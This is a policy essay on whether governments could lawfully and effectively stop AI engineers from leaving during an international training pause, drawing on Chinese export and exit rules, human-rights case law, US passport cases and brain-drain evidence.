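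Suppose a researcher at a Chinese laboratory tells a friend who works in Dubai about an unpublished way of coordinating a large computing cluster. If export law does not control the method, the researcher may have broken a confidentiality agreement but probably not a trade rule. If the final list covers the method, the conversation could be an unlicensed export. The ministry could then decide that the breach might endanger technological security and bar the researcher from leaving China, with no fixed end date.

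The nationality of the person receiving technology could matter as much as where the exchange takes place. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, treats a Chinese citizen's supply of a controlled item to a foreign organization or person as an export. If the law covered a technology, discussing it with a foreign colleague in Shanghai could need a licence, much as it might under the American deemed-export rule. The technology catalogue falls under separate regulations, which focus on transfers out of China.

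The exemption for published work protects much ordinary discussion, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods. The final wording of the list will determine whether it controls unpublished know-how, including knowledge of which ideas failed.

The draft may already have some effect. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Failing to register could count as a breach of the rules on technology trade. To ban anyone from travelling, a ministry would also have to find a possible danger to industrial or technological security.

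Lawyers are already advising companies to prepare. Song and Guan recommend different pre-departure checks for core technical staff and routine business travelers, with written records of what each person may discuss. They single out researchers in AI, chips and quantum technology, and recommend a review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. Companies that follow such advice may restrict travel more than the law requires, because a cautious company may find it simpler to keep an engineer at home than to document what the engineer may discuss.

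### An idled engineer in Hangzhou

Suppose an international pause stops AI training at a laboratory in Hangzhou, and one of its engineers, a Chinese citizen, accepts a job in a country that has not joined the pause. She has not copied any files or shared any information.

The technology ground in Order No. 841 does not apply to her, because she has not broken a rule. The outbound-investment regulation does not apply either, because she is taking a salary rather than investing. If an agency has told her that she needs approval to travel, it can refuse as long as that requirement still applies after she has left her job. If she has formally held state secrets, the declassification period could keep her in China for several years. Otherwise, officials could use the general national-security power in the 2013 law, which does not require a violation.

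China has less control over a specialist once she has left. If she explains controlled methods to her new colleagues and later visits home, Beijing could bar her from leaving again, but she would already have shared the methods, and she could avoid the ban by not returning. Song and Guan explain that under Chinese nationality law, a citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. If she did this, Article 4 would stop applying to her. The order partly addresses this problem by forbidding travel agencies and other intermediaries from helping officials, soldiers and certain other people get foreign nationality unlawfully.

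China could restrict an AI specialist's travel more tightly than any of the democracies could, but mostly through powers that are either very broad or unpublished. This would cause difficulty between states taking part in a joint pause, because Washington could not tell from reading Order No. 841 which engineers needed approval or how often agencies granted it. Chinese officials also adopted the reported controls mainly to stop technology from reaching the United States, not to keep know-how within an international agreement, and during a pause they could still approve a trip to a friendly state that had not joined.

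## When may a state lawfully stop someone from leaving?

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The right applies to citizens and foreigners, whether they are going on holiday or emigrating.

A state may restrict the right to leave by law where this is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. A government enforcing a training pause could plausibly cite national security or, if it feared a worldwide catastrophe, the rights of others. It would have more difficulty showing that keeping a particular engineer in the country was necessary.

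### General Comment 27

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains how states should apply these exceptions. The committee's 18 independent experts monitor compliance with the Covenant. Their comments do not bind states as the Covenant does, but courts give them weight.

A restriction must be based on a law that sets precise criteria and does not give officials unlimited discretion. A statute that let a ministry stop anyone with "sensitive AI knowledge" from leaving, and decide for itself what was sensitive, would probably fail this test. The technology ground in China's Order No. 841 would probably fail too, if the Covenant bound China.

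The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate. It must be able to achieve its purpose, cause no more harm than the purpose justifies, and be the least intrusive measure that would work. Officials and judges must apply these standards to each person's case, decide quickly and give reasons.

The committee says, as an example, that a government may not stop someone from leaving "merely" because that person holds state secrets. The word "merely" leaves room to stop someone who has, for instance, arranged to sell those secrets abroad. That exception is little help to a government that wants to keep every idled engineer in the country, since most of what they know has never been classified.

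States must also protect freedom of movement from private interference, so a government bound by the Covenant should not let companies keep their engineers' passports without good reason. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that distinctions based on national origin would clearly violate the Covenant. So a government could not bar only engineers born in a non-participating state from leaving, even if it thought they were the most likely to go.

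### Which countries are bound?

China signed the Covenant in October 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it. As a signatory, it is expected only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Hong Kong's Basic Law keeps the Covenant in force there, so an engineer in Hong Kong has a right under Article 12 that an engineer in Shenzhen lacks.

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, and Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Russia are also parties. An American engineer would still struggle to use Article 12 in court, because the United States declared when it ratified that judges could not enforce the Covenant's main articles directly. The committee cannot hear individual complaints against the United States, Britain or China, because none of them has accepted that procedure.

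Most of Europe has a stronger system. Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to leave in nearly the same words as the Covenant, and people can take a member state that violates their rights to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. An engineer at Mistral, the AI company in Paris, could bring a case under the protocol, but a Google DeepMind researcher in London could not, because Britain never ratified the protocol after signing it in 1963. British ministers can refuse or withdraw a passport without a specific statute if they consider someone's suspected or planned activities harmful enough to the public interest, although the person can challenge the decision in court.

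### A rocket engineer's passport

*Bartik v. Russia* (2006) was the European Court of Human Rights' first case about a travel ban based solely on knowledge of state secrets. Arkadiy Bartik had joined Raduga, a Soviet state design bureau that developed rocket and space equipment, in 1977 and had promised to keep its secrets. The case arose after he resigned in August 1996.

A few months later his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need for foreign travel. On Raduga's recommendation, the passport office refused to issue one until 2001. A government commission upheld the refusal without giving reasons. The Moscow City Court then tried to find out whether the secret documents he had copied into his workbooks were still sensitive, but the organizations responsible for some of them did not answer its letters. Raduga's deputy director for security testified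 that the bureau's own documents were still top secret, and the court ruled against Bartik. He got his passport in October 2001, after the ban had expired, and later moved to the United States.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russian law allowed the ban and that national security was a legitimate aim. It ruled unanimously for Bartik because Russia had not shown that the ban was necessary. He had returned all classified material before he applied, and Russia did not dispute that he only wanted to see his father. But the law banned every trip, whatever its purpose or length, so the Russian courts had checked only whether the information was still sensitive. They had not considered whether a milder measure would be enough.

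The European Court of Human Rights also doubted that the travel ban protected any secrets. Such a ban could keep secrets inside the country when the Soviet state also censored letters, forbade unsupervised contact with foreigners and prevented emigration. But by 1997 Bartik could write to foreigners or meet them in Moscow, so he could reveal what he knew without travelling. The court found the burden on him especially heavy because he had been unable to go abroad for 24 years, and awarded him €3,000 for distress.

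### Signed consent and extra pay

In the next case, Russia argued that the applicant, Sergey Soltysyak, had agreed to the ban. He was an officer at the Baikonur launch site with access to top-secret information about rocket tests. In 1999 he signed a contract accepting a possible travel restriction, and Russia said he had received a 20 percent pay rise in return. When he retired in 2004, Russia denied him a passport until August 2009.

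The court again found a violation in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011). It observed that Soltysyak could pass on state secrets without going abroad or even meeting anyone. It called Russia's fear that foreign agents or terrorists might abduct him "mere conjecture", since nobody had assessed the risk in his case. By then Russia was the only member of the Council of Europe that still banned private travel by people who had known state secrets. The court therefore required a "particularly compelling justification", which Russia did not have.

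Ten more former state employees and officers won in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). The judges did not accept that the applicants had freely given up their right to leave, because they had signed standard contracts they could not negotiate. Their extra pay had also ended with their jobs, while the travel ban continued.

The facts made the security argument look weak. Gennadiy Berkovich's employer, which designed air-defence weapons, had sent him to France, China and Greece while he had access to secrets, but he could not take a foreign holiday after he left the job. Igor Boldyrev had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times while serving in the army. After he left the army, a Moscow court held that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". His mother died in 2009, and he could not get a passport to attend her funeral.

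Russia had still not repealed the law when the court decided that case. In March 2020 the court was handling similar complaints, including *Baranov v. Russia* (2020). Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention in September 2022.

### Does the reasoning apply to AI know-how?

The Strasbourg reasoning works well for a blueprint, a launch schedule or a written training method, any of which an engineer can send in an encrypted message without leaving home. It is less convincing for unwritten know-how, such as knowing how to tell why a large training run is failing, because much of that would be hard to put in a message.

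The engineer could still give much of this help by video call, and many engineers already operate computing clusters remotely. A travel ban might therefore mainly keep the engineer where local police could arrest them if the law forbade remote work on foreign training runs.

Russia never made that argument, and it might persuade the Strasbourg judges to treat an AI engineer differently from Bartik. But a state would need evidence about the individual to support it. The European institutions have accepted travel restrictions on people who had not done their military service, and on a mentally ill person who had no care arranged at the destination. An engineer who has lost a job and wants to visit relatives has not broken any duty or shown any sign of planning to.

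### The American passport cases

American law protects the engineer less, because the Supreme Court gives foreign travel much weaker protection than travel between U.S. states. The main cases concern passports, which the law generally requires citizens to have when they leave the country.

In the 1950s the State Department refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent, who wanted to attend a peace meeting in Helsinki. It considered him a Communist, and he would not sign an affidavit on the subject. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four, in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The majority held that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" protected by the Fifth Amendment and that any limit on it needs authority from Congress. It found that Congress had given no such authority, so it did not decide whether Congress could constitutionally do so. An AI engineer who was refused a passport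 because of their know-how could cite the ruling if officials relied on a vaguely worded statute.

The facts of Weldon Dayton's case are even closer. Dayton, a physicist, had been offered a research post at the Tata Institute in Bombay. The State Department refused him a passport, citing his association with suspected members of the Rosenberg spy ring and a confidential file he could not examine. In *Dayton v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court overturned the refusal for the same reason as in Kent's case, but did not decide whether the hearing had been fair. That question could arise again if officials relied on secret intelligence about a foreign laboratory's recruiting.

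In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of registered Communist organizations to apply for passports. The law treated every member who wanted to travel as a threat to national security, regardless of what they had done or where they were going, and Congress could have used less drastic means. A law that denied passports to everyone who had worked on frontier training would have the same fault, since it would treat a junior engineer's holiday in Portugal like a senior researcher's move to a foreign laboratory. The comparison is imperfect, because the Constitution protects political association more strongly than it protects technical experience.

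The government won the next case, *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965). The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the State Department's refusal to validate passports for travel to Cuba, with which the United States had broken relations in 1961. By that reasoning, the government could restrict Americans' travel to a non-participating state without proving anything about a particular engineer. But in 1978 Congress limited such restrictions, unless another law authorizes them, to countries at war with the United States, places with armed hostilities, and places where travellers' health or safety is in imminent danger. A foreign training run would not obviously qualify, so the government would probably need a new statute. The restriction would also affect tourists and people with family there.

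Supporters of a travel ban would rely most on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had travelled from country to country exposing the agency's undercover staff. The Secretary of State revoked his passport in 1979 under a regulation covering activities abroad that were "likely to cause serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. Although prosecutors had not charged Agee with a crime, the court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two, holding that freedom to travel abroad is subordinate to national security. It also held that the government had satisfied due process by giving Agee its reasons and offering him a prompt hearing after the revocation.

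The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that revoking Agee's passport might not stop all his harmful activities, whereas the European Court of Human Rights treated a similar weakness as a reason to reject Russia's ban. Agee argued that an American court could order him to obey his secrecy agreement, but he conceded that nobody could enforce the order abroad. The Supreme Court therefore saw limiting his travel as the only means available. A government could likewise argue that an order not to work for a foreign laboratory would be unenforceable once the person had left.

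Officials would have a much weaker argument against an engineer who had only lost a job than they had against Agee, who had announced a campaign and carried it out. If the engineer had signed a contract to lead a prohibited training run in a non-participating state, they could plausibly argue that this would seriously damage foreign policy, especially if Washington had promised its partners to prevent such runs. But Kent's victory offers less protection than it once did. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority against Agee, wrote that the court was in effect cutting back on earlier rulings without admitting it. Congress has since allowed the State Department to refuse passports over large unpaid tax debts, and federal appeals courts have upheld that power.

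All these cases concern citizens. The United States does not issue foreign engineers' passports, but an older immigration regulation lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy could use their scientific training against American defences. A friendly country that had stayed out of a pause would be unlikely to count as an enemy.

### Freedom to choose one's work

An engineer under a travel ban can also lose a job. A companion treaty to the Covenant, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, recognizes a right to earn a living through work that one freely chooses or accepts. China ratified this treaty in 2001, while the United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. China therefore has a treaty duty to respect the choice of work but not the right to leave, while the United States has one only for the right to leave.

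States may limit the choice of work by law to promote the general welfare, and the treaty does not entitle anyone to a particular job. But in *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the Strasbourg court found that Lithuania had acted disproportionately by barring former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs for ten years. By the same reasoning, a ban on all foreign AI jobs would be much harder to defend than a ban on training models above a set size.

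A pause would make even a narrow ban more burdensome, because engineers could not do the same work at home either. But an engineer who could still develop medical software or do safety research in any country would keep most of their career, and could also visit a sick parent, which Bartik could not do.

### Testing a travel ban during a pause

Suppose a democracy that had joined a pause passed a law to keep 300 named engineers in the country for one year. The state would pay their former salaries. Before adding anyone to the list, it would have to convince a judge that the person had know-how a non-participating state could use for a prohibited training run. Each engineer could ask the judge to allow particular trips.

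The table compares this law with three alternatives.

| Measure | Under Article 12 and the Strasbourg cases | Under the American cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exit ban on everyone who has worked on frontier training | Almost certainly unlawful, because nobody assesses the individual | Vulnerable, because it ignores the purpose and destination of the trip |
| One-year exit ban on 300 named engineers, with pay and a judge | Doubtful, unless the state shows that milder measures would fail | Uncertain, because the engineers have not yet done anything harmful |
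| Short exit ban on an engineer who has accepted a prohibited job abroad | Probably defensible if a court reviews it promptly | Probably lawful if officials can show likely serious damage |
| Ban on the foreign work, with free travel | Does not limit the right to leave, but limits the choice of work | The passport cases do not apply |

Supporters of the law for 300 engineers would first argue that if one unauthorized training run could produce a system that nobody could control, even a small reduction in that risk might be worth a year of restricted travel for a few hundred people. The law would also avoid most of the faults that the Strasbourg court found in Russia's system. A judge would assess each person and could allow a visit to a dying parent, and the pay would last as long as the restriction.

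Democracies have stopped people who had done nothing wrong from leaving. From March 2020 until November 2021, Australia barred its citizens and permanent residents from going abroad without an exemption, to stop returning travellers from spreading COVID-19. A federal court upheld the ban. If British police reasonably suspect someone of leaving to take part in terrorism, they can take that person's passport for 14 days, which a judge can extend to 30. Neither is an exact precedent for restricting AI experts, because the Australian rule applied to almost everyone and the British power requires suspicion of a planned act.

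The Covenant lets a government suspend the right to leave during an officially declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A government would find it hard to describe a pause meant to last many years as a temporary emergency.

Opponents would object that the law restricts people for what they know. The engineers learned their skills lawfully, before anyone told them that they could lose their freedom to travel as a result. They also cannot hand back their know-how the way Bartik could hand back his workbooks.

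The government might not keep to the one-year limit either. Know-how would age slowly during a pause, so the government could make the same case for renewal each year. Russia's law had a five-year limit, but a commission could extend it to ten. If the legislature ruled out renewal, the engineers could leave after a year and still have much of their value to a foreign laboratory.

Governments have also used passports against their critics. *Leave or Return*, a digest of human-rights decisions, includes the case of Samuel Lichtensztejn, who complained that Uruguay had denied him a passport to punish him for his opinions on human rights. The Human Rights Committee found in 1983 that Uruguay had violated his right to leave. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to compensate the opposition leader Alexei Navalny for passport restrictions (The Moscow Times, *European Court Orders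 Russia to Compensate Navalny for Passport Restrictions*, 2018).

An official who wanted to silence an AI whistleblower could give a sound technical reason for putting that person on the list, because someone able to expose a secret training run probably knows how to conduct one. A judge might notice the motive, but would depend on the government or the former employer for much of the technical evidence, as the Moscow court depended on Raduga.

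The requirement to use the least intrusive means is probably the hardest one for the law to meet. The state could instead forbid the foreign training work itself, pay engineers to stay, and require them to report foreign job offers. It would have to show that these measures were not enough before it restricted all 300 people, and at the start of a pause it would have little evidence either way.

A government would have a stronger legal position if it banned the dangerous work and asked a judge to stop only those engineers who had taken steps towards doing it abroad. Some engineers would then say they were going on holiday and never come back, but under the Strasbourg judgments, a state cannot avoid that risk by stopping all engineers from travelling abroad.

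## Do restrictions drive talent away?

A restriction that courts uphold can still fail if it causes more experts to leave or stay away than it keeps. Some people may leave before the rule applies to them. Those already abroad may not come back, and potential newcomers may choose another country. Experts who stay may do less, or move to work that attracts less suspicion.

| Effect | Evidence that would show it |
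|---|---|
| People leave early | A jump in departures between a rule's announcement and its start, among people it will cover but not among similar people outside it |
| People abroad do not return | Fewer experts coming home in the restricted field than in comparable fields |
| Newcomers do not come | Fewer applications from foreign students and engineers, while other countries receive more |
| People stay but do less or change field | Fewer papers, grants or patents from those who remain, or moves into unrestricted subjects |

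Comparison groups are important because experts move for many reasons. A researcher who moves from California to Beijing may be avoiding investigators, accepting a better offer or looking after a parent, and the address on their next paper would be the same in each case. Little research isolates the effect of a restriction, apart from the Michigan studies, which found that inventors left for states with weaker noncompetes. The best evidence on scientists comes from a campaign of prosecutions.

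### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions meant to stop economic espionage for China. Because it did not forbid anyone to take a job or leave the country, it is better evidence about the effects of suspicion than about the effects of formal restrictions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. The most common accusation was that they had not disclosed links with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants.

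Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 under the US Department of Justice's China Initiative. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, prosecutors dropped every charge. Most of the court cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended without a conviction, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The department closed the programme in early 2022, citing perceptions that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

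Xie and colleagues measured departures by counting scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later listed a foreign address. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* summarizes the version published in 2023, which found 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Moves there therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760 a year, while moves to other countries less than doubled.

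Departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, but they had already been rising for years. If the 75 percent is measured from 2018, about 1,500 people left that year, and growth at the earlier pace would have brought the number to about 1,800 by 2021. The roughly 800 departures above that level include any that the China Initiative caused, but also people who left because of the pandemic, anti-Asian hostility or China's growing research budgets. Some of the growth may reflect a larger number of Chinese scientists working in the United States.

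Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 university researchers of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Junior faculty and people with federal grants were especially likely to have considered leaving. The survey did not use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases would exaggerate the harm. Many people who think about emigrating never do, and they note that the number who have returned to China is very small compared with the whole group.

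There is also evidence that some people stayed but did less. Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17 percent between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists. The larger fall among Asian American scientists is consistent with the survey, although most of the period came before the China Initiative.

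*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines a related campaign in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, investigated grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost NIH funding for several years. Engineers at private AI companies don't usually depend on federal grants, so the nearest equivalent for them would be turning down a project because it required a clearance or permission to travel.

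### Qian Xuesen

Critics of the China Initiative often compare it to the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist from Shanghai who moved to the United States in 1935. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he had a security clearance and worked on rockets for the American military, which sent him to Germany in 1945 to question Wernher von Braun and other engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

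The Army withdrew Qian's clearance in June 1950 over alleged links with Communists in the 1930s. He denied joining the party. Unable to continue much of his research, he decided to return to China, but officials seized his luggage, detained him for two weeks and forbade him to leave the country. Immigration officials later ruled that the government could deport him as a former Communist, but still did not let him leave.

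For five years Qian lived under surveillance and needed permission to travel outside Los Angeles County. He kept teaching at Caltech but turned to the unclassified theory of control systems, publishing the textbook *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954. He sailed in September 1955, after talks between the United States and China that also dealt with American airmen held in China. The delay was supposed to let his knowledge of secret work go out of date.

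A year later Qian became the first director of the academy that developed China's missiles. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the United States, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Qian had applied for citizenship only the year before he lost his clearance, which suggests that the loss drove him away. His case also shows that a five-year delay can achieve little. Any secrets he remembered had aged, but he could still plan a rocket programme and train its engineers, which was what China needed.

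Qian Xuesen's case does not show how often restrictions drive talent away. Several thousand Chinese students and scholars were in the United States when the Communists took power in 1949, and most of them stayed. Qian is famous because he succeeded, and few people remember the scientists who went home and achieved little. It is also hard to know how much China's missile programme depended on him, because the Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers until 1960.

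A supporter of exit bans could argue from Qian's case that the mistake was letting him go. The order kept him from working for China for five years, and he left only because Washington released him. Critics think the mistake was taking away his clearance in the first place, and his case alone cannot settle that disagreement.

### Do top Chinese AI researchers stay in the United States?

Most of those already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 out of 100 still at American institutions in 2025, after the China Initiative, tighter student visas and the pandemic. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

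The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. With a sample of only 100, the true share who left for China could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 percent. The sample also included only people with a paper accepted at one conference in 2019, so it could not show whether younger researchers were still coming.

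A smaller share of Chinese AI researchers now seems to work in the United States. In the 2019 conference data, 56 percent of researchers with a first degree from China were at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. By 2025, nearly 70 percent of researchers with a Chinese first degree were in China. The two samples may not match exactly, but the change is large. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States, from all countries, has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Restrictions are only one possible reason for this fall. Chinese students who turn down American universities, for example, may fear visa trouble or may prefer to work at a Chinese company such as DeepSeek.

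Reports of senior scientists leaving the United States have become more common. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong of CNN counted at least 85 scientists who moved from the United States to full-time posts at Chinese research institutions between the start of 2024 and their report in 2025. More than half moved in 2025, and over half a dozen of the 85 were AI experts. More than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in the first part of 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). These counts do not measure what share of scientists leave, and reporters may find more cases once they start looking.

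Students' plans may have changed more. *Coming Home*, an overview from the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) in Washington, cites a survey in which Chinese students in science and engineering were roughly split between staying and going home. The overview contrasts this with a stay rate of 87 percent a decade earlier. But the earlier figure describes people who had just earned doctorates, so part of the difference may come from comparing different groups. ICAS also cautions that American policy is only part of the explanation.

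In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, Simon (2026) argues that the United States has benefited from an exceptional "capture effect", in which many of the best Chinese students came for their education and their work strengthened American research. If Simon is right, discouraging new students could do more damage than occasionally losing a professor, though the damage would take years to appear.

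### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Johnston and Zegart's Hoover Institution study found that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek contributors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had returned. Contributors who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there.

The difference comes largely from how the researchers chose their samples. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and followed them for six years. Johnston and Zegart started with researchers who had written papers for a Chinese company. Those researchers would mostly need to be in China to work there, so the sample would leave out most people who stayed abroad. Thirteen people are also too few to establish whether a long stay in America makes someone less likely to return.

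The DeepSeek data are better evidence about where researchers trained than about whether restrictions drive them away. More than half of the researchers with known affiliations had never worked or studied outside China, so American restrictions cannot have driven them out, though fear of those restrictions might have discouraged some from coming. The share was 55.2 percent, less than two percentage points higher, when *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers.

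Experience abroad still seems to matter among the leading researchers. Only ten of the 31 people named on all seven papers spent their entire known careers in China. The 80 contributors who had been affiliated with an American institution averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group in the study, and most of them now work in China. China can staff much of a frontier laboratory with people trained at home, but it still gains a good deal from people who return from abroad.

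### The effects of China's 2026 travel limits so far

Bloomberg's May report on China's new travel approvals, as carried by The Edge Singapore, warned that the policy may force engineers with global ambitions to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* adds that Chinese companies could become less attractive to people who want to work internationally. Bloomberg's September report on specialists' families repeats the May warning, according to InternetUA's summary. None of these accounts describes an engineer who has left early for this reason.

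| Prediction | What people have observed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious engineers leave China earlier | No published count and no named case |
| Start-ups move abroad to escape control | Manus moved in 2025, before the reported approvals; some others have considered moving back to mainland China |
| Researchers abroad hesitate to return | Journalists still report a growing number of returns; nobody has published separate figures for AI researchers since May |
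| Staff at Chinese companies resign or work less | No published evidence; some companies are offering more pay, but competition between them could explain that |

The prediction about early departures is plausible because agencies seem to restrict specialists who have become strategically important. A graduate of 24 may still leave freely, while a senior researcher of 34 may need permission, so an ambitious graduate has a reason to go while it is easy. Researchers could test this by comparing where China's AI graduates of 2027 go with where earlier classes went, and with where graduates in unrestricted fields go.

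Senior staff had less chance to leave early, because officials told people about the new limits privately and announced no starting date. Before those limits, some private-sector AI engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval. Order No. 841 did give public notice, about two months before it took effect in September. No figures are available on whether AI specialists left in unusual numbers during those months.

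Manus has fared better this year than its founders could have expected in the spring. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems at the beginning of June. By October, Manus had raised more than $500 million and its founder, Xiao Hong, was free to leave China again, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). Other founders could conclude that cooperating with Beijing is worthwhile, and also that anyone who wants a foreign company should start it abroad, before there is a valuable product to protect.

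In June, a week after Bloomberg's report, *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described researchers still returning to China in growing numbers. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026), a July commentary, argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Neither is good evidence that the travel limits have no effect, because people who moved in the spring or early summer had probably made their plans before they heard of the new rules.

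The restrictions give scientists at least a clear reason to hesitate before returning to China. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen, an Oxford doctoral researcher, warns scientists that returning can mean losing the freedom to leave. He cites Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, scientists who returned after 1949 and were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution. Yen does not claim that anyone has yet cancelled a return because of the 2026 limits.

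Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks that famous researchers and founders may still have the money and contacts to cross borders, but that visa rules, export controls and scrutiny of travel will hold back students and mid-career engineers. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in an extract published as *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), referring to unwritten know-how. However, China's travel-approval rules are an obstacle for the famous people Li expects to remain mobile.

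### The argument for controls

If border officers enforce an exit ban, it can keep specialists in the country even if they resent it, and they may continue to work. Yen opposes copying China's controls but concedes that they may help China retain key AI staff. He worries that open societies will protect their best researchers' freedom to leave while rival countries keep their own researchers at home.

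East Germany is an extreme example of how the threat of a ban on leaving can drive people out, while the ban itself keeps people in. About 30,000 people left in July 1961, many because they feared the border would soon close. After the government built the Berlin Wall that August, very few could get out.

In a simplified case, 50 of a country's 1,000 frontier specialists would normally leave each year, and an exit ban stops 40 of them. In headcount, the country gains if it loses fewer than 40 others a year because of the ban, counting people who leave before the rule covers them, people who don't come back and recruits who choose another country. The ban would look most successful at first, because it stops departures immediately while the lost recruits add up over time.

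A training pause would change how much these losses matter. A participating state that has stopped frontier training does not immediately need new people to do it, and an engineer who moves from training models to medical software is no longer a concern. People who hurried to leave early would do much more harm, because they would take their know-how with them. If they went to a non-participating state, losing a few dozen of them could matter more than losing hundreds of foreign students to other universities.

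Headcounts also don't measure how much people contribute. China's limits could undercut companies' efforts to keep engineers, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*. ByteDance has offered special stock options to its AI team, and one Chinese robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist. If the limits make an employer less attractive, it may have to pay more to keep the same people, even when they cannot easily leave the country.

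### Keeping people through funding and purpose

Most proposals for the United States try to make staying more attractive. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend spending more on schools and research, making visas reliable, and making the country a place where researchers from anywhere want to build a career. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base*, also want the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers and improve science education at home. Improving schools would take a decade or more to produce frontier engineers, but officials could make visas more predictable within months.

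Xie and colleagues put more weight on removing fear, which could be far cheaper. Their respondents often feared prosecution for paperwork mistakes, so clear disclosure rules and a chance to correct errors might help more than a larger grant. These changes would do less for researchers who leave for a better laboratory.

Yen combines public funding and a sense of civic purpose with some obligations. He suggests that when the public pays to train someone in a strategic field, it could reasonably ask for a cooling-off period, repayment if the person leaves, or reports on later jobs. This is fairer than a surprise exit ban because people know the terms before they take the money. He also wants institutions to consider "flight risk" when they hire and train people, without discriminating by ethnicity or nationality. That would be hard to do well, because a manager with little evidence about a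 person's intentions could easily judge them by where their parents live, and recreate the suspicion that helped to drive people out under the China Initiative.

No study directly compares funding with restrictions for the same group of experts. Yen describes two scientists who moved for better resources, though neither moved for money alone. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing. According to Yen, he also felt that American colleagues had marginalised his ideas and that he was under suspicion because of his origins. Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist, received a criminal sentence for concealing his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme and now works in Shenzhen with resources he did not have at Harvard.

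A pause would also limit what funding could offer idled engineers, since no grant could lawfully give them the largest training runs. Grants could pay for safety research, inspections under the agreement, or medical applications of existing models. Some engineers would find that work as meaningful as their old jobs, but others care mainly about building the most capable system and would still be tempted by an offer from abroad. Annual payments would at least give people a continuing reason to stay, without giving them a deadline by which to leave.

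## Could these controls keep idled engineers out of non-participating states?

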